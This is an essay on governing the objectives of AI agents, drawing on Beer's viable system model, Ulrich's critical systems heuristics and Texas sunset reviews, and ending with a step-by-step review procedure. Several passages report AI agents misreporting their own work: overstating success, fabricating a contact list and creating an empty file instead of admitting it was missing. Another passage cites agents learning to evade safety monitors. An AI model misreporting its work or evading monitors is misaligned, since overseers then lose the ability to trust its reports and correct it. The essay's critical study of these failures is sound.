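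Their rule for granting autonomy could make a bad objective more harmful. Each agent gets an error budget,

*B* = (1 − target) × number of decisions,

and the company gives it more freedom while some of the budget remains. With a target of 99 per cent, an agent that closes 80,000 tickets a month may make 800 errors. Errors include invented actions, breaches of policy and overspending. The support agent could drive away 1,000 customers with polite, permitted messages and use up little of its budget, so the rule would let it handle more tickets. The owners could prevent this by counting lost customers as errors, but only if they already suspected the problem.

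The framework is more helpful on the workload of supervisors. It requires

*V*(people) × *G* ≥ *V*(agents),

where *V* is variety and *G* is how far tools such as automatic summaries extend what people can handle. Ten agents can interact in 45 pairs, and 100 agents in 4,950. A company that makes deployment easier therefore adds to the work of supervision, which Telukunta and colleagues call the zero-touch deployment paradox. They accept that these quantities are hard to estimate.

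Reviews of agents' objectives would face a similar shortage of capacity even if agents never interacted. If employees create 30 agents a day, which is plausible at a company like FICO, and each new objective takes an hour to discuss, the company needs four full-time reviewers for the new objectives alone.

Telukunta and colleagues also ran three studies of public evidence. They classified 62 failures of AI agents and found that 82 per cent involved more than one layer. They had expected a material share of failures to belong mainly to groups of agents or to human oversight, but only 15 per cent did, partly because their rules assigned each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. AI models did the first round of classification. Two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

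In the second study, none of 22 software tools fully covered interactions between agents. The third study scored 35 company deployments and placed all of them in the lowest of five levels. That result depends heavily on the scoring method. The researchers counted anything missing from the public record as absent, and their formula gives extra weight to the weakest layer. All 35 deployments scored zero on interactions between agents, so even with perfect scores elsewhere, none could have exceeded 0.30 out of 1, slightly above the 0.25 at which the second-lowest level starts.

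Enderle compared four popular toolkits for building agents and found no audit function in any of them. Telukunta and colleagues rated the same four as fully covering human oversight. Both findings can be right, because a toolkit that lets a person approve an action may still lack an independent check of finished work.

None of the three studies was suited to finding agents with pointless objectives, because such an agent may never cause a recorded incident and the scoring has no item for reviewing a setpoint. The framework also draws on systems that its designers had run for large companies. They report lessons from this work, for example that override controls stayed reliable only when people practised using them. They do not report measured results or any change of objective.

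### Is an agent a viable system?

Beer called a system viable if it was capable of independent existence. Strix fails this test because Kellogg has to log in every week to keep it running. It also depends on the company that supplies its model. Dependence alone doesn't rule out viability, since a dental practice's front desk depends on the partners for its wages. But receptionists who lost their budget would argue, find savings or look for another employer, whereas Strix would stop running.

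A supporter could use a weaker test. *VSM*, a page that Strix wrote, proposes two conditions for a language model to count as a candidate. The model must be able to choose what to store for its own later use, and it must keep producing output without falling into repetition. Both are useful requirements for an agent that runs for months, but an agent could meet them and still have no way to pay for its computing. The page does not count accepting an identity as a condition, because anyone can write an identity into any model. The same reasoning counts against treating a file of values as a complete policy function, since the file records a purpose that the owner chose.

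Copying an agent causes a further problem. Kellogg has experimented with running Lumen on two or more computers, where copies of its memory diverge and later merge. If one copy's memory prioritized speed and the other's prioritized reliability, someone or something would have to choose between them at the merge. An owner can copy, merge or overwrite an agent's purpose in seconds, so the owner provides the closure that Beer thought gave a system its identity.

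This makes part of Beer's model less relevant. He wanted to explain how organisations survive, but a company has little reason to care whether a particular agent survives. It can switch one off without laying anyone off, and restart it if that was a mistake. The obstacles to dropping an agent's objective come mainly from the people who built the agent or depend on it.

Copying an agent also makes it easier to search for a better objective. If each new objective had a one in ten chance of success, a company with ten copies of the agent could try ten objectives in a single quarter, with a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one would work. But the company would have to divide its customers into ten groups, which would make small differences harder to detect, and about nine of those groups would get a bad objective.

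Shared blind spots are a bigger problem for the fit. Beer relied on argument between internal control and the intelligence function, whose members know and want different things. Two agents built on the same language model can fill these roles and still overlook the same fact. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance 33 per cent of the time. Employees also share assumptions, especially after years at the same company, but a company can't staff both departments with identical people.

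The most convincing unit of analysis is therefore a team of people together with the agents they run. The team has a budget to defend and members who can disagree about its purpose, and its agents can do some of the work of operations, coordination, audit and intelligence. The principle of recursion applies down to the team but not to the agents within it. An agent that directs a dozen others may need coordination and audit of its own, but the team still has to decide that agent's purpose.

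### Who complains when agents do the work?

Employees can often tell that a target is pointless before their managers do. Many respondents to the LeadDev survey, for instance, considered token use an ineffective measure of AI's impact, a judgement no one could have reached by counting tokens.

Suppose the dental practice had a receptionist phone patients instead of using an agent. After a month of filling every cancelled slot from the standby list, the receptionist might tell the practice manager that the calls were a waste of time, or might quietly stop making them. The complaint would alert the manager to the problem, and stopping the calls would limit the effort wasted on a bad target. The reminder agent sends every message without raising the problem, and its 93 per cent confirmation rate looks like success.

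The loss is smaller than it first appears, because workarounds also hide problems. A receptionist who stopped phoning patients might still mark them as confirmed, and the target could stay in place for years because nobody suffered from it. Employees also complain about useful work they dislike. An agent usually leaves a fuller record of its actions than a person does, which helps a reviewer who already has a reason to look.

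An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for that record. One reader who runs several agents told Enderle that the agents consistently overstate their success, for example by reporting a deployment as clean when it had needed three retries. Enderle replied that an agent has "no incentive to report friction". Employees grumble about retries, delays and awkward exceptions, but agents may leave them out of the reports that managers read.

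In 2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village spent four days searching for a contact list that didn't exist. They were organising an event when one of them made up a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. The agents kept searching even though people repeatedly told them that the list wasn't real. Reid and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' stored memories and shared files, which kept reinforcing the mistake.

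The agents ran on models from several companies, but this variety did not prevent the error. A team of employees would probably have included someone who refused to keep looking for a fourth day. However, this is only one episode, and developers have since replaced the models involved. Newer ones may be better at recognising an impossible task.

Owners could ask their agents to complain. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, 10 of which have worthless objectives, and asks each agent every month whether its work still seems useful. If 80 per cent of the agents with worthless objectives complain, and 10 per cent of the others do, the company receives 8 justified complaints and 99 unjustified ones. Only about 7 per cent of the complaints are justified, but reading 107 complaints to find 8 of the 10 worthless objectives is much less work than reviewing all 1,000 agents.

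These rates are invented, and the real ones could be much worse. Reid and colleagues note, while discussing permissions, that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority. An agent may also lack the relevant facts. The reminder agent can't tell that the standby list fills every gap unless someone gives it access to the list. Objections from 20 copies of one agent are also weaker evidence against a target than independent objections from 20 employees, because the copies may all be repeating the same mistake.

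Incentives could make this channel unreliable too. Reid and colleagues warn against training agents on safety monitors' scores, because the agents may learn to evade the monitors. Similarly, a company that preferred agents that complained less would end up with agents that keep quiet about problems.

A more reliable way to preserve complaints is to leave some of the work with people. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for humans, mainly to maintain their skills and attention. The company with the support agent could keep 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly tickets for staff, who would hear directly from customers about problems that don't show up in the agent's closure rate. The staff would also need a manager who wanted to listen, since Argyris's newspaper managers had plenty of direct experience of their problems and still asked for a better financial system.

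### A cheaper intelligence function

Agents may also let organisations study the outside world continuously, which many have never done. Suma, the wholefood cooperative, went for years without anyone in that role, and few small organisations can spare a person for it. An agent could check prices, regulations and competitors every night, even for a company with a single employee.

Kellogg describes an agent that manages customer records and regularly scans them for important changes, such as a customer becoming less friendly. At the company with the support agent, a similar scan might have linked closed tickets to customer departures months before anyone asked. An agent assigned to the intelligence function would keep reporting during a crisis because, unlike a manager promoted from operations, it has no old job to go back to.

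Using agents to review objectives could save a lot of money. Suppose a company with 1,000 agents wants to check every week whether outside events have affected each objective. At 15 minutes per objective, this would take 250 hours a week, or about seven full-time analysts. If an agent could do each check for 50 cents, the weekly cost would be $500. However, a bad check would cost the company more than the 50 cents spent on it, and if the same model did both the work and the checks, it could make the same mistakes in both.

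Even if the checks worked well, they would shift the burden to the policy function. If 2 per cent of the weekly checks raised a serious doubt, people with authority would have 20 objectives to consider each week. At half a day each, this work would occupy two of them full time. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in software, where far more code led to only slightly more releases. Suma's planning group, which did not use AI, reached the same bottleneck when it considered many strategies and proposed none.

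## Who should decide whether an objective is worth pursuing, and by what standard?

The people who settle doubts about agents' objectives need a standard, and the viable system model doesn't provide one. It describes what an organisation needs to survive, and an organisation can survive while doing useless or harmful work. The social scientist Werner Ulrich criticised the Chilean project along these lines in 1981, and Beer's defenders have answered only part of the criticism. Ulrich's own method is a set of questions that helps reviewers notice whom they have left out, but it doesn't determine what they should conclude. AI systems can gather evidence for a review and argue either side, but people who can be held to account should decide.

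### Survival and worth

Beer got his first ideas for the model from an army unit that was viable. He recalled that its soldiers kept discipline in the barrack room through terror and violence, which met every requirement of a military unit "in its ends, though not in its means". Someone who asked only whether the unit could hold together would have had no reason to object to the violence.

The same problem arises with governments. Beer wrote that a "gang of thugs" took over Chile's presidency in 1973. A military government also has operations, internal control and a policy function, and it may balance the present against the future competently. The five functions alone don't distinguish it from the elected government it overthrew.

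Beer accepted that existing is not enough. He cited universities as organisations that exist without being effective, and hospitals as organisations that exist without being efficient. But we can judge whether a university is effective only against an objective, and someone has to choose that objective.

An objective can also help a company survive without being worth pursuing. Suppose that each of the 1,000 customers the support agent drives away each month would have brought in $50 of profit instead of $150. The company saves $110,000 in staff time and loses $50,000 in profit, so the agent now earns it $60,000 a month. Suppose also that each of the 20,000 customers whose tickets the agent has taken over from staff spends an extra 12 minutes struggling with it. That comes to 4,000 hours a month, or $80,000 at $20 an hour. The agent helps the company survive, but the company and its customers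 together are $20,000 a month worse off. At $15 an hour, the gain and the harm would cancel out. Whether to keep the agent depends on how much the customers' time should count, which the company can't learn from its own finances.

### Ulrich's critique of the Chilean project

Ulrich published his criticism in the article *A critique of pure cybernetic reason*. Thomas (2006) sets out the criticism's main steps and then argues against it in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*

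Ulrich began with Immanuel Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is, and practical reason, which guides people in deciding what ought to be. Ulrich thought Beer's model belonged wholly to theoretical reason. He also distinguished between control and motivation. A system has intrinsic control if it can keep itself stable without an outside controller, and intrinsic motivation if it chooses its own purposes and takes responsibility for them. In Ulrich's view, a viable system controls itself but gets its purposes from elsewhere.

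A Chilean textile mill that noticed a cotton shortage and solved it in time would have had intrinsic control, but its workers might still have had no say in what the mill made or for whom. Ulrich concluded that Project Cybersyn's built-in purpose was "a one-sided efficiency of production" and that the project had missed a chance to make workplaces democratic. He called the result closer to "managerial fascism" than to democratic socialism. That phrase is hard to justify for a project that never controlled much, but Medina's later research supports the complaint about democracy, since workers at the Yarur mill didn't know the project existed.

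Other critics had similar worries. Patrick Rivett asked who controls the controller. Peter Checkland objected that Beer's supposedly autonomous units would get only as much freedom as the cohesion of the whole system allowed. John Adams attacked a lecture in which Beer called liberty "a computable function of effectiveness" for any system "whose objectives are known". Adams pointed out that this left out disputes about objectives. Beer and Allende seemed to consider such disputes a remote possibility, although Chileans were bitterly divided over objectives at the time.

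Beer made one function of his model responsible for purpose and worried about who belonged to it, so Ulrich went too far when he argued that Beer had ignored where purposes come from. But Beer gave the people in that function no standard for judging purposes. A company that follows his model will make someone responsible for deciding whether the support agent should exist, and that person will still have to work out whether customers' time matters.

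### How Beer's defenders reply

Thomas answers Ulrich with an idea from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who compared a person's freedom to a space to play in. That freedom depends on the obstacles inside the space, its size and who set its boundaries. Thomas argues that Ulrich considered who set the boundaries but neglected the size. Allende's coalition estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless and half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Higher production could have made these people freer even if they had no part in planning it.

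This reply works for Chile because almost everyone agrees that children should have enough to eat. But that judgement doesn't come from Beer's model, and few AI agents have objectives with such obvious value.

Thomas also argues that the model is value-free, like a scientific law, so nobody can hold it responsible for how people use it. For a review of objectives, this concedes Ulrich's main point, because a value-free model can't show that an objective is worthwhile. Thomas's argument doesn't excuse the people who apply the model either. Elstob's (1998) review of Ulrich's book *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* reports Ulrich's view that professionals can never excuse themselves by claiming that they merely provide tools. For example, a consultant who designs a review of AI agents chooses whose complaints will reach it.

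Espejo gives policy-makers wider duties than Beer did. They are accountable to the organisation's owners, who in the Chilean case were the people, according to Allende, and they must work out who should take part in policy debates. Espejo also expects people in the organisation to deal with the guardians of society's values. All this comes close to Ulrich's concerns. However, part of Espejo's method for managing complexity assumes that people already agree on the system's purpose, and the support agent's managers and customers might not agree on it.

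The systems theorist M. C. Jackson at first criticised the model as "unitary, functionalist", which roughly means that it treats an organisation as a set of parts serving one shared purpose. Espinosa (2025) says in *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach* that Jackson has become more supportive over the decades, and that Beer's followers have dealt with several of his objections. Espinosa is one of those followers and helped to start the audit project in Colombia. Cooper (2024), in *New Horizons for VSM*, adds an account of power and personal relationships to the model, which suggests that some supporters still see a gap there.

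These replies defend the model as a way to organise a decision about purpose, but they don't make it a source of standards. Schwaninger makes the ambitious claim that the model gives necessary and sufficient conditions for viability, but even that doesn't imply that a viable company's objectives are good.

### Four questions about the support agent

Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics in the 1980s as a method for examining boundary judgements. These are decisions about whose interests, which facts and which values count. Every plan depends on these judgements because no plan can consider everything or serve everyone equally.

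Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, lists twelve questions, three each about motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. He recommends asking each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. A difference between the two answers reveals a boundary that people have yet to settle.

The computer scientist Steve Easterbrook (2012) reworded the questions more plainly for a university course. Four of them are about who benefits, who is in charge, who has expertise and who speaks for the people affected. A critic of the support agent might answer them like this.

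| Question | How things are | How they ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | The support department, because its costs fall | Customers with problems, as well as the company |
| Who decides? | The support managers, who chose the closure rate | Someone who also sees how many customers leave |
| Whose knowledge counts? | That of analysts who read the agent's dashboard | Also that of staff who talk to customers, and of customers who gave up |
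| Who speaks for the people affected? | Nobody | Someone outside the department who contacts customers after their tickets close |

Ulrich defines the decision-maker as whoever can change the measure of success. A company can use this definition to find its policy function in practice. The directors may have approved the agent, but if the support managers can replace the closure rate with another measure and the directors never look at the measure, the managers are making the policy. If a contract with the agent's supplier sets the closure rate as the measure for three years, nobody in the company can change it until the contract ends.

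The question of who speaks for others is the easiest to overlook. Ulrich includes people who can't speak for themselves, such as future generations. For the support agent, the people who go unheard are customers who left without complaining. A survey of current customers would miss them.

An answer to one question can change the answers to others. Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, recommends considering facts, values and boundaries in light of one another. If the company decides that customers' time matters, the extra 12 minutes become a relevant fact, and someone has to measure them. If the measured figure is 40 minutes, managers who were content with the savings may reconsider how much they value them.

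Ulrich thinks no method, including these questions, could lead to correct boundaries. For him, only a legitimate decision-making process can justify the effects that a choice of boundaries has on other people. Even the list of people to consult is a boundary judgement. Beer stopped the regress of standards with closure and recursion, whereas Ulrich leaves it to democratic institutions. His approach works better for a country than for a company, because a company's customers have no vote.

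Ulrich's method also has practical limits. A master's student who tried the questions in interviews told him that people appreciated the idea but found the wording hard to understand. Ulrich replied that most people need only a short version once they understand what each question is for. He bases his confidence largely on teaching students and professionals, who learned quickly and enthusiastically, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions afterwards.

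One advantage of the questions over a technical audit is that people don't need technical expertise to discuss them. Ulrich argues that experts and ordinary people are equals when they discuss boundaries, because expertise doesn't establish whose interests should count. A customer who can't read the support agent's code can still point out that nobody asked customers what they wanted.

### Who should hold the decision?

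A company has at least five candidates for the policy function, and each has a serious weakness.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Incentives | Power to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that owns the agent | Knows the daily work but sees few effects elsewhere | Its budget and reputation may depend on the agent | Immediate |
| Executives | Can compare departments, mostly from summaries | Want savings and may have backed the project | Full within their own area |
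| Board | Knows the company's aims but little about any one agent | Answers to the owners and has less attachment to the project | Full, but slow |
| Independent unit | Has to learn about each agent from other people | Has no stake in the agent, but gains from having reviews to do | Only what the executives or board grant |
| People affected | Know what the agent does to them | Suffer from its faults but don't pay to run it | Usually none |

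The owning team is a poor judge of whether its agent should continue, for the same reason that Argyris's consultants were poor judges of their own projects. The team's opinion deserves more trust when it wants to drop the agent, because it is then arguing against its own interest. A company can reasonably let teams retire their own agents without much discussion if nobody else depends on the work, but it should be more careful about letting them decide to keep an agent running.

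Executives are the natural people to decide on objectives that affect several departments, because they are the lowest level of management that sees both the support agent's savings and the customers it loses. But they tend to be attached to their past choices. Grove and Moore could agree to leave the memory chip business only after imagining that the board had replaced them.

A board can't study hundreds of agents, but it can settle questions that apply to all of them, such as whether a saving justifies wasting customers' time. If it leaves these questions to each department, the company will have inconsistent standards. The board should also decide whether the objectives are worth pursuing for the few agents that could seriously harm many people.

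An independent unit has the best incentives for finding evidence, but if it has no power, its findings may change nothing. Giving it the final decision is also a problem, because its staff would be choosing purposes for work they don't do and whose consequences they don't bear.

People affected by an agent have knowledge that nobody else can fully replace. Beer advised anyone who finds a system oppressive to "get out", but he added that leaving makes no difference to the system unless the person who leaves is irreplaceable. This makes leaving a weak form of protest. The company with the support agent lost 1,000 customers a month, but nothing changed because managers could blame a price rise. Some people also can't easily leave, such as patients of the only dentist in town.

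Suma's members helped decide policy, but they also worked there, so they bore the costs of their decisions. Customers who don't pay for support staff might vote to keep a person on every call, whatever the expense. The people an agent serves may also disagree with each other. Some patients, for example, want reminders, while others find them a nuisance.

*Towards Fourth-Order Cybernetics in AI Governance* (Jiříčková, 2025) proposes that small companies share the oversight of AI with their employees, clients and users. In one of the paper's invented examples, a lender has an ethics committee of finance experts and customer advocates that reviews contentious decisions. Users can also report problems for the company's governance bodies to consider. The paper doesn't test the proposal. It also doesn't give users a way to overrule those bodies, so in practice companies might only listen to users'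 complaints.

None of the five candidates combines good knowledge, good incentives and enough power. Thomas quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that asking who should rule had confused political philosophy and wanted to ask instead how institutions can stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. A company can likewise ask how much damage each candidate could do with a particular power.

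Suppose a customer representative suspects that the support agent is driving away 1,000 customers a month, each worth the original $150. Returning to the old closure rate for a month would cost $110,000 in staff time. If the suspicion is right, it would also save $150,000 worth of customers, for a net gain of $40,000. The change is therefore worth ordering only if the chance that the suspicion is right exceeds 110 ÷ 150, or 73 per cent. Testing the suspicion by sending 270 random tickets to staff would cost only about $1,500.

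The company can therefore let many people demand a test, including the customer representative, the independent unit and any employee who deals with customers. It should let fewer people stop the agent, except when the harm is severe or impossible to undo, such as sending patients' records to strangers. An executive outside the owning team should decide whether to keep the agent, using standards set by the board. If that executive refuses to act on a test, they should have to give the representative a reason, because the right to produce evidence has little value if the decision-maker can ignore it.

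### Can AI systems do the reviewing?

Companies with hundreds of agents will want AI systems to review objectives, because few people have the time and authority to do it. But an AI reviewer might overstate the quality of its own work, or share the blind spots of the agents it reviews. A company should therefore test its chosen model on the kind of reviews the model will do.

AI systems are most useful for gathering evidence, because people can check what they find. A reviewing agent could link closed tickets to customer departures, or find out how quickly the dental practice fills cancelled appointments. A person could then recheck a random sample of its reports. If the agent reports on 1,000 objectives and misreports 50, rechecking 50 at random gives a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one bad report. If it misreports only 10, the chance is 40 per cent.

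Random checks are poor at catching rare failures. The person checking an AI reviewer's work should check more heavily where the reviewer is most likely to be wrong, for example when it assesses agents built on its own model or relies on those agents' summaries of their work.

AI systems are suited to arguing over whether a project should continue because they have no careers to protect, whereas few employees want to argue that a colleague's successful project should end. A company could ask one system to make the best case for keeping the support agent, another to make the best case for dropping it, and a third to argue on behalf of customers who have left. The company would need to check each case, since a capable model can write persuasively for almost any conclusion, and all three might overlook customers' time if nobody had recorded it. The third system is also a poor substitute for real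 customers, so before relying on its case, the company should telephone some of those who left and compare their reasons with the ones the system gave.

The decision about whether an objective is worth pursuing is harder to hand over to a model. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but accuracy can't establish whose interests should count. If the directors disagree about whether the company exists partly to serve elderly customers, someone still has to settle that question, even if a system can predict profits perfectly.

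Companies already let rules make many decisions, and Intel's rule for allocating factory capacity did better than its strategists for a while. A company could reasonably let an AI system retire duplicate agents if people chose the criteria and can reverse the results. Under Ulrich's definition, those people remain the decision-makers because they can change the measure of success. They lose that role if they approve every recommendation without understanding it. If an elderly customer then asked why the company no longer offers a human on the phone, employees could repeat the system's conclusion but not defend or change it.

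## How would a review of agent objectives run, step by step?

A company could give every agent's objective an expiry date and require someone outside the owning team to renew it. Before each renewal, other staff would gather evidence, test how the agent affects the people it deals with, and debate the renewal with the agent's owners. Nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on AI agents, but governments and other organisations have tried most of its parts. The closest precedent is the sunset law, which American states have used since 1976 to review public bodies, with mixed results.

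### How Texas decides whether an agency should exist

A sunset law ends a public body on a fixed date unless lawmakers vote to keep it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* separates the threat of termination, which forces a decision, from the framework lawmakers use to review past performance.

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that a review starts with whether the state still needs the agency, then turns to how well the agency works. The agency writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff collect confidential comments from the public, do their own research and publish a report. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds a hearing where the agency can reply and anyone may testify. It votes on its recommendations at a later meeting.

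The legislature makes the final decision. If it renews the agency, the next expiry date is typically 12 years away. If it passes no bill, the agency has up to a year to close.

### Seven steps for AI agents

A company could adapt this process as follows. "New" marks a proposal without a known precedent.

| Step | Who does it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the objective, with an expiry date | Owner of the agent | Case: Texas. New: listing assumptions and a trigger |
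| 2. Gather outside evidence | Staff who don't own the metric | Theory: Beer's intelligence function. Case: Texas staff reports |
| 3. Audit real outcomes | Staff outside the owning team | Theory: Beer's audit channel. New: a random trial for each important objective |
| 4. Keep an alarm channel open | Anyone who sees serious harm | Theory: Beer. Case: one developer's agent, with difficulty |
| 5. Hold a hearing | Owners and intelligence staff | Theory: Beer's argument between Systems 3 and 4. Case: Texas |
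| 6. Keep, amend, replace or retire | An executive outside the owning team, or a panel | Case: Texas. New: the division of work between them |
| 7. Check that the decision took effect | Staff who took no part in the decision | Case: Texas compliance reports |

The support agent, the invented example whose closure rate rose while customers left, might have this entry in the register.

| Field | Entry |
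|---|---|
| Objective | Solve customers' problems at lower cost |
| Owner | Head of support |
| Reason | Each ticket the agent closes saves $5.50 in staff time |
| Main assumption | Customers are no more likely to leave after dealing with the agent |
| Trigger for an early review | More than 733 extra departures a month among the 20,000 customers whose tickets staff used to handle |
| Expiry date | Twelve months from approval |
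| If nobody renews it | Staff take back those 20,000 tickets within 30 days |

The assumption is the most useful field because it gives someone outside the support department a specific belief to check. The last field prevents accidents, such as switching off a fraud detector because a meeting ran late. Each entry therefore needs a safe fallback and time to carry it out.

In the second step, finance staff might match closed tickets with cancelled accounts, and someone might phone customers who left. Reviewers should also look for changes outside the company, such as a rival that now has a person answer every call. When Texas reviews a regulatory agency, it also asks whether the agency's performance measures fit its mission. Asking the same about the AI agent would have cast doubt on the closure rate.

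The staff who gather evidence should have to recommend one of the four decisions, so that they don't end up like Suma's planning group, which proposed nothing. They should also attach a dated forecast of what will happen without a change.

The alarm channel is for harm that can't wait for a hearing. Kellogg had trouble building signals for such a channel and let his agent record its own successes. A company would do better to use signals that the agent doesn't write, such as formal complaints, disputed payments and calls from staff. Any employee could contact a named executive, who would have to reply within a working day and could pause the agent immediately. Sending one customer's details to another would justify a pause. A slow rise in departures probably wouldn't reach the alarm channel, so the company also needs the audit in step 3.

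### Turning the break-even point into a trigger

The support agent's savings cover its losses until it drives away about 733 extra customers a month, or 3.67 per cent of those whose tickets it has taken over from staff. The owner should recalculate the trigger whenever the value of a customer or the cost of staff time changes.

The company can't apply this trigger to its total departures, since a price rise could easily cause another 733. It needs to compare similar tickets, so software would pick some at random from the kinds the agent has taken over and send half of them to staff. Without random selection, staff would probably get the hardest tickets, whose customers may be angrier to begin with.

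If 2 per cent of customers leave in a normal month, the departure rate at the trigger is 5.67 per cent. The number of tickets each group needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.0567 × 0.9433) / (0.0567 − 0.02)² ≈ 425.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, split equally between the two directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of this size. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. A slightly more careful version of the formula, which averages the two departure rates when setting the false-alarm limit, gives 429, so the company needs about 430 tickets per group.

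Detecting a rate of 7 per cent takes only about 270 tickets, because a wider gap is easier to distinguish from chance. Sending 430 tickets to staff at $5.50 each costs $2,365, about 2 per cent of the agent's monthly saving.

Suppose that 30 of the agent's 430 customers (7.0 per cent) leave within a month, compared with 9 of the 430 whom staff helped (2.1 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.1 to 7.6 percentage points. The agent is almost certainly driving customers away, but the interval includes the break-even gap of 3.67 points, so the company could still be making money from it.

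A trial of this size can show harm without showing that it exceeds the saving. If the true gap is 5 points, the company would need about 3,700 tickets per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap exceeds the break-even point. The larger trial would cost about $20,000 in staff time, half of what the company loses each month at that gap. The executive could order the larger trial or act on the best estimate.

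### The hearing and the decision

At the hearing, the intelligence staff present the trial and the support managers reply. Both sides should see the evidence a week beforehand and say in advance what result would change their minds.

The support managers, who know things that the trial's designers don't, might point out that 23 of the agent's 30 lost customers had billing disputes, although only 172 of the 430 tickets were billing disputes. From this, they estimate that the 8,000 billing disputes among the 20,000 tickets cause 900 of the 1,000 extra departures.

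| Option | Staff time saved | Profit lost from departures | Net monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps all 20,000 tickets | $110,000 | $150,000 | −$40,000 |
| Staff take back billing disputes | $66,000 | $15,000 | +$51,000 |
| Staff take back all 20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without the managers, the intelligence staff might have recommended taking back all the tickets. The estimate for billing disputes is uncertain because it rests on 23 people and somebody found the pattern after seeing the results. The company should repeat the trial on the new arrangement before relying on it.

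The executive can keep, amend, replace or retire the objective. Keeping it means giving it a new expiry date. Amending it might mean asking the agent to solve routine problems at lower cost without making customers more likely to leave. Replacing it could mean having the agent help staff answer billing disputes, with no target for closing tickets. Retiring it means dropping the work and, unless the agent has another objective, switching the agent off.

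Here the executive would probably amend the objective and should write down why. As at Suma, the decision could take effect after a week, to leave time for objections, unless waiting could cause serious harm.

The final step is to check the change twice. After 30 days, someone checks that the instructions, metric and permissions have all changed and that billing disputes go to staff in practice, because the support team could approve the new wording and still reward its managers for the old closure rate. After three months, the same person checks whether fewer customers are leaving, because the change might work as planned and still not help customers.

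### How many objectives can one meeting settle?

A company with 400 objectives and four possible decisions for each needs

400 × log₂ 4 = 800 bits

to record a full review. A quarterly meeting that settles 20 objectives supplies 20 × 2 = 40 bits. At that rate, reviewing everything once would take 20 meetings, or five years. If objectives expire every year, the meeting supplies 160 of the 800 bits and other people have to supply the remaining 640, which is 320 objectives.

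The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has a much lighter load. It has 134 bodies to review over 12 years, or about 11 a year, and a permanent staff to study them.

If the company expects to keep 85 per cent of its objectives, amend 5 per cent, replace 5 per cent and retire 5 per cent, an efficient record of the decisions needs only about 339 bits. A short record doesn't shorten the meeting by itself, because nobody knows which objectives need changing until somebody has examined them. The central meeting saves time only if other people examine most objectives and send it the exceptions.

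Longer reports wouldn't solve the problem either. Beer observed that people can invent many strategies for a firm and then find them useless because its channels can't carry them. If the company wrote 400 excellent reports but a meeting had time for only 20, the people attending would ignore the rest or approve them unread.

The central meeting has 80 places a year. If it reserves 20 for alarms and appeals, it can take 60 scheduled reviews, or 15 per cent of the 400 objectives. Panels drawn from several departments would have to settle the other 340. With ten panels, each would review 34 objectives a year. At half an hour per objective, that takes each panel about four hours a quarter, which is manageable as long as no panel member judges an agent from their own team.

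The company then has to decide which 60 objectives the panels should pass up. They should be those for which a panel lacks the authority or the knowledge to decide:

- agents whose costs fall mainly on customers or on another department, such as the support agent;
- agents that could cause severe or irreversible harm;
- cases in which the panel and the owner still disagree after looking at the evidence;
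- questions about values that affect many agents at once.

The last kind gives the meeting the most influence for the time spent. If 50 agents deal with customers, one ruling on how much customers' time is worth settles that question for all 50, and the panels can apply that ruling.

If more than 60 objectives meet these conditions, the company has to hold more meetings, give panels more authority or run fewer agents. With 4,000 objectives, the same meeting could review only 2 per cent of them even with no places reserved, so the company would need another level of panels between the existing panels and the meeting.

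Triggers can also overload the meeting. Suppose the company runs a test like the support agent's on every objective each quarter. Even if no agent were doing harm, 2.5 per cent of the tests would wrongly suggest harm, producing 40 false alarms a year, enough to fill half the meeting's places. Reid and colleagues warn that in systems with many agents, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

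Requiring a second test before passing a case up would reduce the 40 false alarms to about one, but it would also lower the chance of catching a real problem at the break-even point from 80 to 64 per cent. The company should therefore act on a single test where the possible harm is serious.

The decisions delegated to the panels also need their own check. If the panels wrongly kept one objective in ten, an auditor who re-examined 20 of their 340 decisions at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake.

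### What stops the review becoming a formality?

The Texas record suggests that regular review leads to change far more often than to abolition. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of reviews) and another 54 while transferring or merging their work, for a combined 16 per cent.

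Most agencies may deserve to exist, so a low rate doesn't prove that the reviews are a formality. Since 2001, 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature have become law. The commission also reports a return of $17 for every $1 it has received since 1985, although it benefits from a high figure and much of the figure rests on estimates. In 2025, for example, its staff expected that placing prison inmates in rehabilitation programmes faster would save over $147 million in five years, more than the $135 million in net savings from all that year's changes together. That change left the prisons' objective the same.

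In the same year, the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass a bill for it. Another department now runs the lottery, so a count of abolished agencies would include the commission even though its work continues. A company can make the same mistake if it counts retired agents after giving their pointless tasks to other agents, so it should count the objectives it drops instead.

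Reviewers also need the power to shut down the agents they review. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025), nine of the 12 bodies in the 2024–25 cycle were not subject to abolition. Other employees will notice if a company exempts its chief executive's favourite agents from shutdown.

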